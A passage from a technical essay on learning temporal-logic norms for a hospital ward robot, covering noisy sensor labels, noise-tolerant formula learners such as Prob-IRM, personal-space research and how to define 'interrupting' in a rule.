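0.95x + 0.02(8,550 − x).

The actual number is 171, which gives the correct answer, x = 0. But the result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the designers believe that the false-alarm rate is 1%, they would calculate 91 violations in about 601 near steps, or 15%. If they believe it is 3%, they would get a negative count, x = −93, and could at least tell that something is wrong. The correction also assumes that the detector errs equally often at every speed, which would be false for a camera whose picture blurs when the robot moves fast.

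### Errors that produce no violations

Now suppose the detector has no false alarms, and its 25 misses are exactly the steps in which the person nearby was in a wheelchair, because it never recognizes such a person. Its sensitivity is still 95%. The robot is slow in all 475 steps labeled near_person, so R1 fits perfectly. The 25 wheelchair steps are among the 9,525 unlabeled steps, and they raise the number of those in which the robot is slow from 950 to 975. Being slow with nobody near breaks no rule, so a learner that scores violations would not detect the increase.

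The learned formula is identical to R1, so the staff who read it would approve it, whereas the noisy recording would have led somebody to check the camera. But near_person now excludes people in wheelchairs, so a robot that obeys the formula passes them at full speed.

In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) measured how differently random and systematic errors affect a program that learns a finite automaton by asking which sequences of symbols are acceptable. They generated random automata, distorted the answers, and compared each learned automaton with the original. They flipped verdicts or replaced symbols at random in some distortions, and in a systematic one they also accepted every sequence for which a running count over its symbols ended at zero or below.

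| Distortion | Sequences with a wrong verdict in the data | Sequences on which the learned automaton is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips of the verdict | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Random flips of the verdict | 1% | 12.6% |
| Random changes of symbols | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| Random changes of symbols | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Systematic | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Systematic | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The program filtered out most random errors when they affected no more than about 0.15% of the sequences. But when 1% of the verdicts were wrong at random, the learned automaton was wrong on 12.6% of the sequences. The program never filtered out systematic errors, however few there were, and the automaton it learned from data with such errors was closer to the distorted data than to the original.

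### Unknown error rates

Random label errors can also hide which proposition a norm depends on. Suppose a nurse repeatedly marks whether the robot ought to be slow. The camera's near_person label and the microphone's in_conversation label each agree with the marks 90% of the time, and their disagreements with the marks are independent. The nurse may be going by whether a person is near. In that case the camera is wrong 10% of the time, and the microphone is always right, but conversations coincide with people being near only 90% of the time. Or the nurse may be going by conversations, with the microphone wrong 10% of the time and the camera always right. Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of labels and marks. More data of this kind therefore cannot tell them apart, but measuring the camera's error rate would.

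This is an instance of a general result from around 1990. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) describes the result. If each proposition has its own unknown error rate, and the rates exceed 2ε, no learner can guarantee a rule with an error rate of at most ε, however much time and data it has. If the rates are known, efficient methods can learn rules that are simple conjunctions. Random errors in the verdicts are much easier to handle, and learning remains possible at any error rate below one half.

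Cheraghchi and colleagues propose that the learner should return a short list of candidate rules, at least one of which is accurate. They prove that this works for short conjunctions if the propositions are sufficiently independent, and that the list would have to grow exponentially for majority rules. On a ward, people who are talking are usually also near, so the independence condition probably fails. Even so, a list containing both of the nurse's possible rules would be more useful than an arbitrary choice between them.

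The nurse wants the robot to be slow near people, and a rule fitted to one camera's errors may become wrong when the hospital buys a better camera. Cheraghchi and colleagues accept fitting a rule to noisy labels for a device that only has to make predictions from data with the same noise. That reasoning is weaker for a norm, even if the robot uses the same camera as the learner.

### Formulas that fit most of the examples

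The usual way to tolerate errors is to look for a formula that fits most of the examples. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, define the loss of a formula φ on a sample S of traces with verdicts as

loss(S, φ) = (number of traces in S that φ misclassifies) / (number of traces in S),

and look for the smallest φ whose loss is at most a threshold κ. Like Neider and Gavran's learner, theirs tries formulas in order of size. At each size it gives a solver some constraints that must hold, such as the grammar of the logic, and one optional constraint per trace, which holds if the formula gives that trace the right verdict. The solver satisfies as many of the optional constraints as it can. Preferring small formulas is essential, because a large enough formula can fit any sample by listing the differences between its good and bad traces,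 errors included.

In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested a tolerant learner and an exact one on 148 samples from 12 known formulas. They flipped 5% of the labels and let the tolerant learner misclassify up to 10% of the traces (κ = 10%). It was often far faster than the exact learner, and usually found a formula when the exact one ran out of its 900 seconds. On 300 recorded traces of a robot pushing objects, the choice of κ determined the rule. In 37 seconds the learner found a formula of size 2 that misclassified 19.33% of the traces, and in 38 minutes it found one of size 3 that misclassified 15.67%. The sample does not determine whether κ should be 20%, which allows the first formula, or 16%, which rules it out. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) describes another noise-tolerant learner, which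 also defines loss as the fraction of traces misclassified.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that researchers can adapt many efficient learners to reach any desired accuracy if each label is wrong independently with the same probability, as long as that probability stays clearly below one half. Errors in human labels are less regular because experts find some cases harder to judge than others, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out. For example, nurses would agree that a robot must not speed past a patient, but they might disagree about whether a robot waiting silently beside a conversation is intruding on it.

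A threshold on misclassified traces helps little with the 10,000-step recording, in which every verdict is right. Suppose the learner receives the recording's 100 traces as examples of good conduct, together with 100 examples of bad conduct. R1 is false on about 82 of the good traces, so its loss is at least 41%, while a formula that accepts every trace has a loss of 50%. A threshold κ high enough to admit R1 would also admit many useless formulas, some of them smaller than R1.

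The threshold has the opposite fault for wheelchair users. Suppose 6 of 200 recordings show the robot speeding past a wheelchair user, and the staff have rightly judged them unacceptable. These recordings have no near_person label at those moments, so R1 is true of them and wrongly classes them as acceptable. They are the only evidence that the detector misses wheelchair users. The loss is 3%, so with κ at 10% the learner returns R1 and stops. With κ at zero it would reject R1 and search for a longer formula, but no proposition in the vocabulary refers to wheelchairs, so the result would probably depend on some accidental feature of the 6 recordings. The designers would learn more by watching the misclassified recordings than from either formula.

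### Formulas that fit a corrected trace

Fahim and colleagues allow for label errors by assuming that each recorded trace differs from the true one in at most k labels. For each recording, the learner builds the set of all traces within that distance and counts the recording as explained if the formula gives the right verdict on at least one of them. For a trace of two steps over two propositions and k = 1, the set contains the recorded trace and the four traces that differ from it in one label.

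Fahim and colleagues corrupted traces from known formulas and compared their learner with Gaglione and colleagues' method. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four settings, their learner returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which leaves out the temperature and reverses the direction of the rule. A second test used six short formulas, one of which was G ¬p, a standing prohibition like R2. For that formula, Gaglione and colleagues' method, which was built for verdict errors, returned G p, which requires what the true rule forbids. Fahim and colleagues' learner returned ¬p, which forbids p only at the first step. They had allowed at most one wrong label per trace in this case.

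Fahim and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and reasonably count their formulas as partial recoveries, but none of the ten settings in the two tests produced the true formula. The 10,000-step example would lead us to expect the loss of the G operator, because a single wrong label refutes the "always" part of a rule.

The groups also grow quickly. A 100-step trace over the ward's five propositions has 500 labels, so with k = 2 its group has 125,251 members. In the 10,000-step recording, near_person alone averages 2.15 errors per 100 steps, so k = 2 would often be too small.

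### Prob-IRM

Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, learns a reward machine while an agent trains with it. It starts from recorded episodes in which every proposition has a probability at every step, for example 0.65 for coffee. It samples ten possible traces from each episode using these probabilities, so coffee is present at that step in about six or seven of them. It then deletes the steps at which nothing holds and merges consecutive repeats, so "nothing, coffee, coffee, nothing, office" becomes "coffee, office".

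Identical traces become a single example, and its weight increases with the number of copies. A likely trace thus weighs more than an unlikely one. Prob-IRM also scales the weights so that successes, failures and unfinished episodes each have their due influence. ILASP, a program that searches for logical rules to explain examples, then looks for the reward machine that minimizes

length of the machine's rules + total weight of the examples it gets wrong.

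Prob-IRM applies only a small penalty for ignoring a rare trace, which probably comes from a sensor error. During training, it compares the outcome that the reward machine predicts for each episode with the actual outcome, and it learns a new machine when the average mismatch is too large.

The weighting can also remove rare but genuine parts of a task. In an example by Parac and colleagues, the agent succeeds by reaching either cell A or cell B. Adding a transition for B carries a penalty of 6 and ignoring the example with B carries a penalty of 5, so the learner leaves B out, even though every label is correct. With more episodes, it can switch to a machine that accepts only B, and then back. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice. To preserve rare behavior, Prob-IRM adds examples generated from the previous machine, but this protects only what an earlier machine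 already contained. A ward norm with a rare exception, such as "be slow near people unless a nurse has called an emergency", could lose the exception in the same way.

The experiments describe noise by sensor confidence, with values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Confidence is the probability that a detection is right, not the share of steps on which the sensor is right. For a proposition as rare as coffee on the 108-cell grid, by Bayes' rule, a confidence of 0.8 requires sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%. The ward's camera has a confidence of 475/665, or 0.71, below the lowest value tested.

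In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first proposition the task requires is noisy. If no single proposition comes first, two sensors are noisy. The comparison below is with ISA, an earlier learner that treats every detection as a fact and has to explain every example.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee, go to the office | Solves it at all three levels | Solves it at 1.0, much worse with noise |
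| Fetch coffee and mail, go to the office | Solves it at all three levels | Solves it at 1.0, even worse with noise |
| Visit four places in order | Solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 | Solves it at 1.0, does not converge with noise |
| Touch three colored balls in order | Solves it at all three levels | Solves it at 1.0, much worse with noise |
| Touch four colored balls in order | Solves it at all three levels | Fails even at 1.0 |

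Prob-IRM usually did about as well as an agent with a correct, handwritten reward machine, but it took longer to train. ISA ran out of time on the last task, so its failure there isn't evidence about the effect of noise. On the other four tasks, ISA succeeded with perfect labels, but noise in one or two sensors spoiled its results. A neural network with memory but no reward machine failed on all the office tasks, even with perfect labels.

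Prob-IRM performs worse on long sequences. Parac and colleagues extended the task of visiting places in order, with all sensors at a confidence of 0.8. The agents did well with up to three places, but their performance declined with four and dropped sharply with five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the share of episodes that succeed without a label error, which falls exponentially with the length of the sequence. If every detection has a 0.8 chance of being right, five in a row are right only 33% of the time. Lower confidence also increases the share of training time spent on ILASP's search, which on the four-place task averaged 2% at a confidence of 0.9 and 27% at 0.8. Everyday etiquette can easily involve five steps, such as knocking, waiting for an answer, entering, greeting the patient and delivering the medicine.

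Prob-IRM keeps probabilities instead of applying a threshold, and one experiment tested that choice. With all sensors at 0.8, a proposition has a probability of 0.8 when its sensor fires and close to zero when it does not. A threshold of 0.7 therefore reproduces the sensors' raw output, and the agents learned the coffee task well. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every proposition, and the agents learned nothing. On the ward, a cautious-looking threshold of 0.75 would delete all 665 reports of near_person.

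Prob-IRM succeeded at 0.7, while ISA, which also used raw sensor output, failed even with fewer noisy sensors. The ability to leave some examples unexplained therefore probably matters more to Prob-IRM than the probabilities do.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the handwritten machine. The handwritten machine can go straight from start to finish if the coffee and office sensors fire together, so the probability of a false finish accumulates over a long episode. The learned machine accumulates this probability more slowly. Because its advantage comes from handling these sensors better, it is not necessarily a better description of the task. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, which presents an earlier version of the method, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) also ran the coffee task with all sensors noisy. They put the limit for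 reliable use at a confidence of about 0.75, and at 0.5 training did not finish within 24 hours.

The most realistic test replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Parac and colleagues rate the classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of occurrences a classifier reports with the share of its reports that are right, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average score was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Prob-IRM and the agent with the handwritten machine both fell short of the best behavior. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the other agent, so most of the loss came from the classifiers and not from learning the machine.

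### Prob-IRM's assumptions on a ward

Prob-IRM treats the propositions as independent given their sensor readings. This fails for the ward's propositions because interrupting is defined as the robot speaking during a conversation. If in_conversation and interrupting each have a probability of 0.7, independent draws produce the impossible combination of an interruption without a conversation 21% of the time. The two labels probably also depend on the same microphone, so a quiet voice would cause both to be missed.

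The method also tracks the machine's state with Independent Belief Updating, so repeated reports from one spot make its state estimate overconfident. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments, but a robot that waits beside a coat stand for several minutes would be a harder test.

Prob-IRM requires known error rates and keeps them fixed. Measuring them for coffee requires a map of the grid, but for in_conversation somebody has to decide which exchanges count as conversations, and two observers may well disagree. An average rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. The camera's average sensitivity is 95%, although it never detects people in wheelchairs. Prob-IRM would use that average to assign every step without a report the same probability of near_person, about 0.3%. The sampled traces would then place a person near the robot as often in steps where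 the corridor was empty as in steps where the robot passed a wheelchair user.

Finally, Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode ends and whether it succeeded. The outcome can therefore be used to check the labels. In the coffee task, a trace that ended in success must have contained coffee, whether or not the sensor fired. The same check applies to the task's prohibition on stepping on decorations, because a violation ends the episode. Parac and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable if a supervisor, such as a human, can judge the outcome accurately.

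Breaking R1 does not end the run, and a patient whom the robot interrupts may not complain, so a violation may leave no sign in the recording. Sampling the labels cannot make up for this. Drawing near_person for the 10,000-step recording from its probabilities (0.71 with a report and 0.003 without) labels about 500 steps, and the robot is fast in about 145 of them. The resulting violation rate is 29%, no better than the 26% in the raw labels, because the sampling does not depend on how the robot behaved.

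A staff member could label the recordings afterwards, but some labels would be wrong, and Prob-IRM does not allow for wrong labels. Fahim and colleagues' method does, with one parameter for wrong labels (k) and another for misclassified recordings (κ), but the designers would have to choose both values before they know the rule.

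## Propositions whose definition does not match the concept

Even if the ward robot's detectors never make an error, the robot can still behave badly, because the staff may not mean "within two meters" by "near" or "speaking during a conversation" by "interrupting." A better camera or microphone cannot correct this mismatch, since the labels already agree with the definitions. The designers have to compare the definitions with people's judgments, and people differ on what counts as near or interrupting.

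### Where two meters is the wrong measure

Strangers in an elevator stand well within two meters of each other. Edward Hall observed in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) that Americans in a crowded elevator keep their hands at their sides and don't look at anyone for more than a moment. R1, G(near_person → slow), causes little trouble here because a robot that stands still counts as slow. But a learner that had only seen the robot keep its distance in corridors might have learned G(¬near_person), and a robot that obeyed this rule could never share an elevator.

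People in a queue show that they are waiting by standing close behind the person in front. A robot that always stopped two meters short of the next person at the pharmacy window would leave a gap that others would step into.

A sleeping patient neither sees the robot nor steps into its path, so the main disturbance is noise, which carries further than two meters and passes through a curtain. If the robot's motor is no quieter at low speed, R1 prolongs this disturbance, because the robot needs at least eight seconds to cover the four meters around the bed at less than half a meter per second, but only four seconds at one meter per second.

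The two-meter circle also extends as far behind a person as in front of them. Someone facing away from the robot cannot see it coming and may step backward into it, while someone facing the robot may feel that it is heading for them.

Finally, the circle passes through walls. This fault has no effect while the robot relies on a camera, which cannot see into the next room. If the hospital replaced the camera with location badges, the robot would start to slow down for nurses on the other side of a wall, even though the badges would report every distance correctly.

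### What research on personal space has measured

Hall began by talking to his colleague George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still. They wrote down each distance at which both agreed that the voice had shifted. This gave eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four zones, each with a close and a far phase.

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 18 inches (0.46 m) | Comforting, whispering |
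| Personal | 1.5 to 4 feet (0.46 to 1.2 m) | Talking about personal matters |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet (1.2 to 3.7 m) | Impersonal business, working together |
| Public | beyond 12 feet (3.7 m) | Speeches, public figures |

The robot's two meters fall in the middle of the social zone. Hall warned against reading the zones as general facts about people. He based them on observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mostly from the northeastern United States and many of them in business or the professions. He called the zones a first approximation and added that noise, poor light and people's feelings toward each other change the distances.

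*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) is the largest comparison between countries, covering 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. Each participant imagined being one of two figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm and marked how close a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person could come during a conversation before it became uncomfortable. For strangers, the national averages ran from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, with England near one meter (Jarrett, 2017, *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*). People in Saudi Arabia wanted more distance from those closest to them than Argentines wanted from strangers (Quartz, *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person*).

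Romania had the highest average but also the smallest sample, with 56 people compared with 614 in Croatia, the largest. If Romanians vary as much as Croatians do, the Romanian average is uncertain by about 8 cm either way, which is small compared with the 60 cm gap. The Romanian sample had 48 women and only 8 men, but women preferred only about 4 cm more distance from strangers than men did.

Preferred distances also vary within a country. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports that Croatian participants preferred an average distance of 108.86 cm from strangers, with a standard deviation of 28.74 cm. If the answers follow a bell curve, about three in ten Croatians fall outside the range between the Argentine and Romanian averages. A one-meter threshold would be too small for 62% of Croatians, and a two-meter threshold would be too small for fewer than one in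 a thousand.

By this measure the ward's two meters are generous, and the designers could defend them as a deliberate margin, but the evidence supports that defense only for people who are awake and standing still. Sorokowska and colleagues asked about conversations with another person, not about a machine driving past, and they note that real behavior may differ from preferences marked on paper. People who walk need more room. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* reports that a moving pedestrian uses a zone extending about 4.5 meters ahead to see what is coming. If the robot and a nurse approach each other at one meter per second each, R1 requires the robot to slow down one second before they would meet. A threshold of 4.5 meters would give it more than two seconds.

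Studies disagree about whether personal space depends on direction. Yu, Xiong and Lee (2020), in *An Investigation Into Interpersonal and Peripersonal Spaces of Chinese People*, had assistants approach 71 participants from eight directions. The participants wanted the most distance in front and the least behind. *The Influence of Human Body Orientation on Distance Judgments* cites earlier experiments, some in virtual environments, in which people also stayed further from others' fronts than from their backs. But *Interpersonal Distance in the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* argues that controlled experiments support a roughly circular space with a radius of about one meter, and that Hall's larger zones are based only on observation.

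Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2026), in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation*, reviewed 39 experiments and concluded that no single shape describes the space people find comfortable around a robot. In one study they describe, participants wanted more distance behind them than in front, perhaps because they could not see what was coming. Thirty of the 39 experiments took place in laboratories, and 23 varied only one factor at a time, so they give little guidance for a ward where posture, speed and direction change together.

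More exact distances would not have solved the ward designers' problem, because the detector measures interpersonal distance and the norm depends on personal space. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* separates interpersonal distance, which anybody can measure, from personal space, which researchers can establish only afterwards, from how people react when somebody enters it.

### One proposition in several rules

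The right threshold also depends on why nearness matters. R1 concerns comfort and collisions, but the rule that the robot may speak only when somebody is there to listen, G(robot_speaks → near_person), concerns being heard. Hall noticed that a receptionist who sits less than ten feet (3 m) from a visitor feels almost compelled to talk, so a listener three meters away may well count as near for this purpose. A rule against reading out a patient's medicines when other people are near would need an even larger threshold, because Hall found that people up to twenty feet (6 m) away can overhear a conversation in the social zone.

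If all three rules use near_person, two meters is too short for the last two. The robot would stay silent toward a visitor three meters away and read out a prescription with a stranger five meters away. If a designer raised the threshold to six meters to protect privacy, R1 would make the robot move slowly through most of the ward. The designers could define three propositions instead, but they would have to know all three rules before the learner had found any of them.

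### Learning the threshold from demonstrations

Instead of choosing a distance, designers can let a program learn it from the staff's driving. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, developed a method that learns the formula and the boundaries of its propositions together. Each proposition p has the form

p holds in state x exactly when g(η(x), θ) ≤ 0.

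Here η(x) is a quantity the program can compute from the state, such as the position of a robot arm's hand, and θ is a list of numbers that the program learns. In the experiments g describes a box, so θ gives the positions of the box's sides. The designers choose η, g and the number of propositions.

The method assumes that demonstrators try to minimize some quantity, such as the length of their path, while obeying the rule. A detour is therefore evidence that the rule prohibited the direct path. The program formalizes this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations and inequalities that the best path under given constraints must satisfy. They imply that a constraint can bend the best path only where the path touches the constraint's boundary, so the program looks for box sides that would make the demonstrated bends necessary. To find the formula, it proposes a candidate and searches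 for a path that also satisfies the candidate but has a lower value of the minimized quantity. If such a path exists, the candidate doesn't explain why the demonstrator didn't take it, and the program rejects the candidate.

In one simulation, a drone had to visit three regions and avoid a building. After one demonstration, the program had learned where the drone had to go and what it had to avoid, but had given one of the regions the name the designers meant for the building. After four demonstrations, it had recovered the formula, the boxes that defined the three regions and the building, and the weights in the demonstrator's cost function. In a later experiment with a physical robot arm, Chou and colleagues supplied the boundaries of all fifteen propositions, and the program learned only the formula.

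The method's guarantee of finding a formula consistent with the demonstrations assumes that the true parameters lie in its search space. For near_person this assumption could easily fail. Suppose the designers fix the form "a person is within d meters" and let the program learn d. The nurse who steers the robot slows down 2.4 meters from people who face it and 1.2 meters from people who face away. The learned rule must hold in every demonstration, so d cannot exceed 1.2, because the robot was still moving fast just beyond that distance from people's backs. The program would choose 1.2, since a smaller value would explain even less of the slowing. It would then treat the earlier braking in front of people as inefficiency, which the method tolerates because real demonstrators are imperfect. The robot would drive at full speed toward people who face it until it was 1.2 meters away.

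More demonstrations of the same kind would not change the answer. The designers could discover the mistake by checking where the unexplained braking occurs, since a clumsy driver would probably brake too early everywhere, not just in front of people. They could then give the proposition separate distances for the front and the back. But if the nurse was actually watching whether people had noticed the robot, the new definition would also be wrong, and its two adjustable distances would let it fit the demonstrations well enough that the mistake would be harder to notice.

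### Speech during a conversation

The definition of interrupting has no threshold to adjust. Several very different acts meet it, and at least one kind of interruption does not.

| What the robot does while a nurse and a patient talk | interrupting, as defined | An interruption in the ordinary sense? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" when the nurse tells it to wait | Yes | No | Yes |
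| Greets the patient just as the nurse's last word ends | Yes | Probably not | Usually |
| Calls out in mid-sentence that the patient's drip has come loose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Announces clean linen in mid-sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Announces clean linen while the patient searches for a word | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plays a silent video on its screen between them | No | Yes | No |

The designers might instead define interrupting as the robot speaking at the same time as somebody else. The rule would then permit the announcement made while the patient searches for a word, and it would still forbid the warning about the drip.

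Emanuel Schegloff, a founder of conversation analysis, which studies recordings of talk turn by turn, distinguished overlap from interruption. Anyone can hear overlap on a recording, but calling it an interruption means complaining that the speaker had no right to the turn. Schegloff also described kinds of overlap that speakers do not treat as a problem, such as starting just as the other person is finishing, saying "mm-hm" to show attention, helping to find a word, or joining in a greeting.

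In *What does an interruption sound like?*, Hilton (2018) played scripted audio clips to 5,000 speakers of American English and asked whether the people in them seemed friendly, attentive or intent on interrupting (see also Stanford News, *Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation*, 2018). Listeners were more likely to hear an interruption when the second speaker overlapped for longer and spoke louder and faster. But how the second speaker's turn related to the first speaker's mattered even more than the amount of overlap.

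Listeners disagreed most about clips in which two people talked at the same time while agreeing and staying on topic. Those whom Hilton calls high-intensity speakers, who are uncomfortable with silence, found these conversations friendlier than ones with pauses between turns. Low-intensity speakers heard simultaneous talk as rude, whatever its content. Hilton describes the two groups as the ends of a spectrum, with most people in between.

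Almost all listeners agreed that clips were highly interruptive when the second speaker also changed the subject or raised their voice. Even for these clips, men rated a woman who interrupted as ruder, less friendly and less intelligent than a man who read the same script, while women showed no significant bias. Hilton concludes that interruption is a judgment about who has the right to speak at a given moment, not a measurable property of the sound. She adds that a person can interrupt without overlapping anybody, for example by preventing somebody from finishing a story.

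A fixed coding rule can still capture much of the concept. Okamoto's team coded transcripts of 86 group discussions twice, once using only syntactic criteria and once also considering the speakers' intentions and what they said. A factor analysis indicated that both methods measured the same underlying thing, although gender and subculture affected how the coders applied them. A simple definition may therefore be good enough to compare groups of conversations. But the ward robot has to judge single remarks, and an error that would average out over many conversations can leave a patient without a warning.

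### A robot that classified interruptions

Cao, Moon and colleagues built a robot that reacts to people who interrupt it (*Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, 2025). They distinguish disruptive interruptions from three cooperative kinds, in which the interrupter agrees, offers a word or asks for clarification. To see how people handle interruptions, they first coded 246 of them in popular videos of discussions, talk shows and press briefings, and judged 130 to be disruptive.

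In the experiment, 21 participants talked with the robot about survival in a desert and capital punishment, and interrupted it 121 times. Two coders judged 92 of the interruptions disruptive and 29 cooperative. Thirteen of the cooperative ones were remarks such as "yeah" or "okay", which Cao and colleagues say elsewhere do not count as interruptions.

The robot's overall scores look high partly because it avoided many hard decisions. It stopped at once whenever it heard its name or the word "stop", and it finished its sentence if less than two seconds of speech remained. The language model had to identify the speaker's intention for only 55 interruptions.

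| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Intention identified by the language model | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| The same, counting the 43 cases in which the robot heard its name or "stop" | 87 of 98 (89%) |
| Interruptions that the robot handled successfully | 104 of 111 (94%) |
| Estimated success if the robot had always stopped talking | 85% |
| Estimated success if the robot had ignored every interruption | 27% |

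Of the 55 interruptions, 30 were disruptive, so a program that always answered "disruptive" would have been right 55% of the time. The language model did clearly better but misclassified 8 of the 30 disruptive interruptions as cooperative. Four of these mistakes did no harm, because the robot treated the disruptive remark as a request for clarification and answered the question anyway, which was what the participant wanted.

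The two coders agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Hilton's listeners had no shared coding scheme, and they disagreed. High agreement between coders who apply the same categories shows that the categories are clear, but not that patients and nurses would draw the line in the same place.

The ward robot has the opposite task, since it must avoid interrupting others. This is easier in that the robot does not have to guess its own intentions. But it still has to predict how the people it talks over will take its remark, and they may judge a machine by different standards than a person. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study regarded the robot as a tool and thought their own speech should always take precedence over the robot's.

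### Whether R2 contains a norm

This disagreement among listeners supports an argument against rules like R2, G(¬interrupting). Calling an act an interruption already implies that it is wrong, so R2 amounts to "never do wrong by interrupting", which nobody would dispute but which gives no guidance. All of the guidance comes from the detector that decides when interrupting holds, so staff who read the formula learn very little about what the robot will do.

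Schegloff and Hilton both support the claim that "interruption" expresses a judgment, but the judgment need not be final. Somebody who says "sorry to interrupt, but your drip has come loose" admits to interrupting and gives a good reason for it. Researchers also use the word without implying blame, as Cao and colleagues do for remarks that help the speaker. The word most plausibly combines a description with a presumption of wrongness that a good reason can overturn. Philosophers use "thick concepts" for terms that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel" or "rude".

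On this reading, if interrupting includes justified interruptions, R2 has plenty of content but is too strict, because it forbids the warning about the drip. If interrupting covers only unjustified interruptions, R2 is correct, but somebody has to decide which interruptions are justified before applying it.

The ward's designers, however, defined interrupting to hold exactly when in_conversation and robot_speaks both hold. Both can be checked without judging whether anyone did wrong, so the argument's premise is false for this detector. The proposition's name is still misleading. A nurse who reads "the robot never interrupts" will think of the linen announcement and approve the rule, without noticing that she has also approved silence when a drip comes loose.

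The argument is much stronger against a detector that learns from human verdicts. Suppose nurses mark 2,000 recorded remarks as interrupting or not, and the designers train a classifier on the marks. R2 now means roughly "never do what these nurses would call interrupting". It still singles out one kind of wrong, allows no exceptions and relies on the judgment of a particular group of people, but everything that distinguishes one remark from another is in the classifier. If the nurses were all high-intensity speakers, the robot might chime in with an agreeing remark while a patient talks, whereas a robot trained by low-intensity speakers would stay silent. Both robots would follow the same formula, and retraining the classifier with new nurses could turn one into the other without any change to R2.

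Rule learners make this outcome more likely because they prefer short formulas. G(¬interrupting) has three symbols, and G(in_conversation → ¬robot_speaks) has five. If both fit the recordings equally well, the learner returns the shorter one, which does not state the conditions because they are built into the designers' word "interrupting". If the classifier is trained on the staff's own verdicts, R2 will also fit recordings of the same staff nearly perfectly, as long as they avoid what they call interrupting. This fit shows that the staff's behavior is consistent with their verdicts, but it is not evidence that the learner has identified what they count as interrupting.

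The same objection applies to R1, but less strongly. Choosing two meters for near_person, or half a meter per second for slow, means deciding how close is too close and how fast is too fast. But a norm in a definition is hidden from readers only if nobody publishes the definition or nobody could understand it. The designers can print these numbers beside the formula, and a nurse can check them with a tape measure and a stopwatch.

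Cao and colleagues' robot has both kinds of definition. It treats an agreeing remark of one or two words as encouragement and a longer one as something to acknowledge. If a disruptive interruption comes in the first five seconds of the robot's turn, the robot classes it as aggressive, says that it wants to finish its thought, and summarizes the rest before giving way. Later in its turn, it gives way at once. A formula such as G(disruptive → X ¬robot_speaks) would show none of these rules of etiquette. Cao and colleagues could document the word limit and the five-second threshold, but not whatever leads the language model to call one remark disruptive and another a request for clarification.

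### Rewriting R2 in neutral terms

One reply to the argument is to avoid loaded words altogether and write the rule as

G(in_conversation → ¬robot_speaks).

With the designers' original definition, this formula is equivalent to R2, so the robot would behave as before, but a reader can now see what the rule forbids. The robot must not answer a nurse who speaks to it in the middle of a conversation, say "excuse me" to begin a necessary interruption politely, or warn anybody about a loose drip, a wet floor or a fire. On a busy ward, where somebody nearby is nearly always talking, it would rarely be allowed to speak.

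Cao and colleagues' videos suggest how much acceptable speech a rule against speaking during somebody else's turn would exclude. Nearly half of the interruptions in them, 116 of 246, were cooperative, and the rule would have banned these along with the disruptive ones. The videos are of talk shows, so the proportion may be very different on hospital wards, but some of the speech excluded there would certainly be welcome.

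The neutral rule also allows actions that it should forbid, such as rolling between the speakers or playing the robot's silent video. If in_conversation becomes false after a few seconds of silence, the robot could announce the linen while a patient is working up the courage to ask about a diagnosis.

The obvious repair is to add exceptions:

G((in_conversation ∧ ¬addressed ∧ ¬urgent) → ¬robot_speaks).

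The proposition *addressed* would hold when somebody speaks to the robot. It is fairly neutral, and most people would agree about it most of the time. They would disagree more about *urgent*: a loose drip is urgent and clean linen is not, but a meal that is getting cold or a doctor who is waiting in another room is harder to classify. To call a message urgent is to judge that it justifies an interruption, so *urgent* reintroduces the judgment that the designers removed from *interrupting*.

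The designers could replace "urgent" with a list of neutral conditions, such as a fire alarm, a fall or a detached drip. Each condition would be easy to check, but the robot would have to keep quiet about any danger not on the list. Keeping "urgent" would cover every case, but whoever or whatever applies the word would have to decide what counts.

The neutral wording still has an advantage over R2 while the designers are developing the rule. A nurse who reads G(in_conversation → ¬robot_speaks) can object at once that the robot must be able to warn people, but "the robot never interrupts" gives her no reason to object. Before settling on either wording, the hospital could ask ten nurses and ten patients to judge the same fifty recorded remarks separately. It could then test a proposed definition against the remarks on which nearly everyone agrees. Where the judges split evenly, any definition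 will contradict about half of them, and the hospital has to decide whose judgment the robot should follow.

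## Norms the vocabulary cannot express

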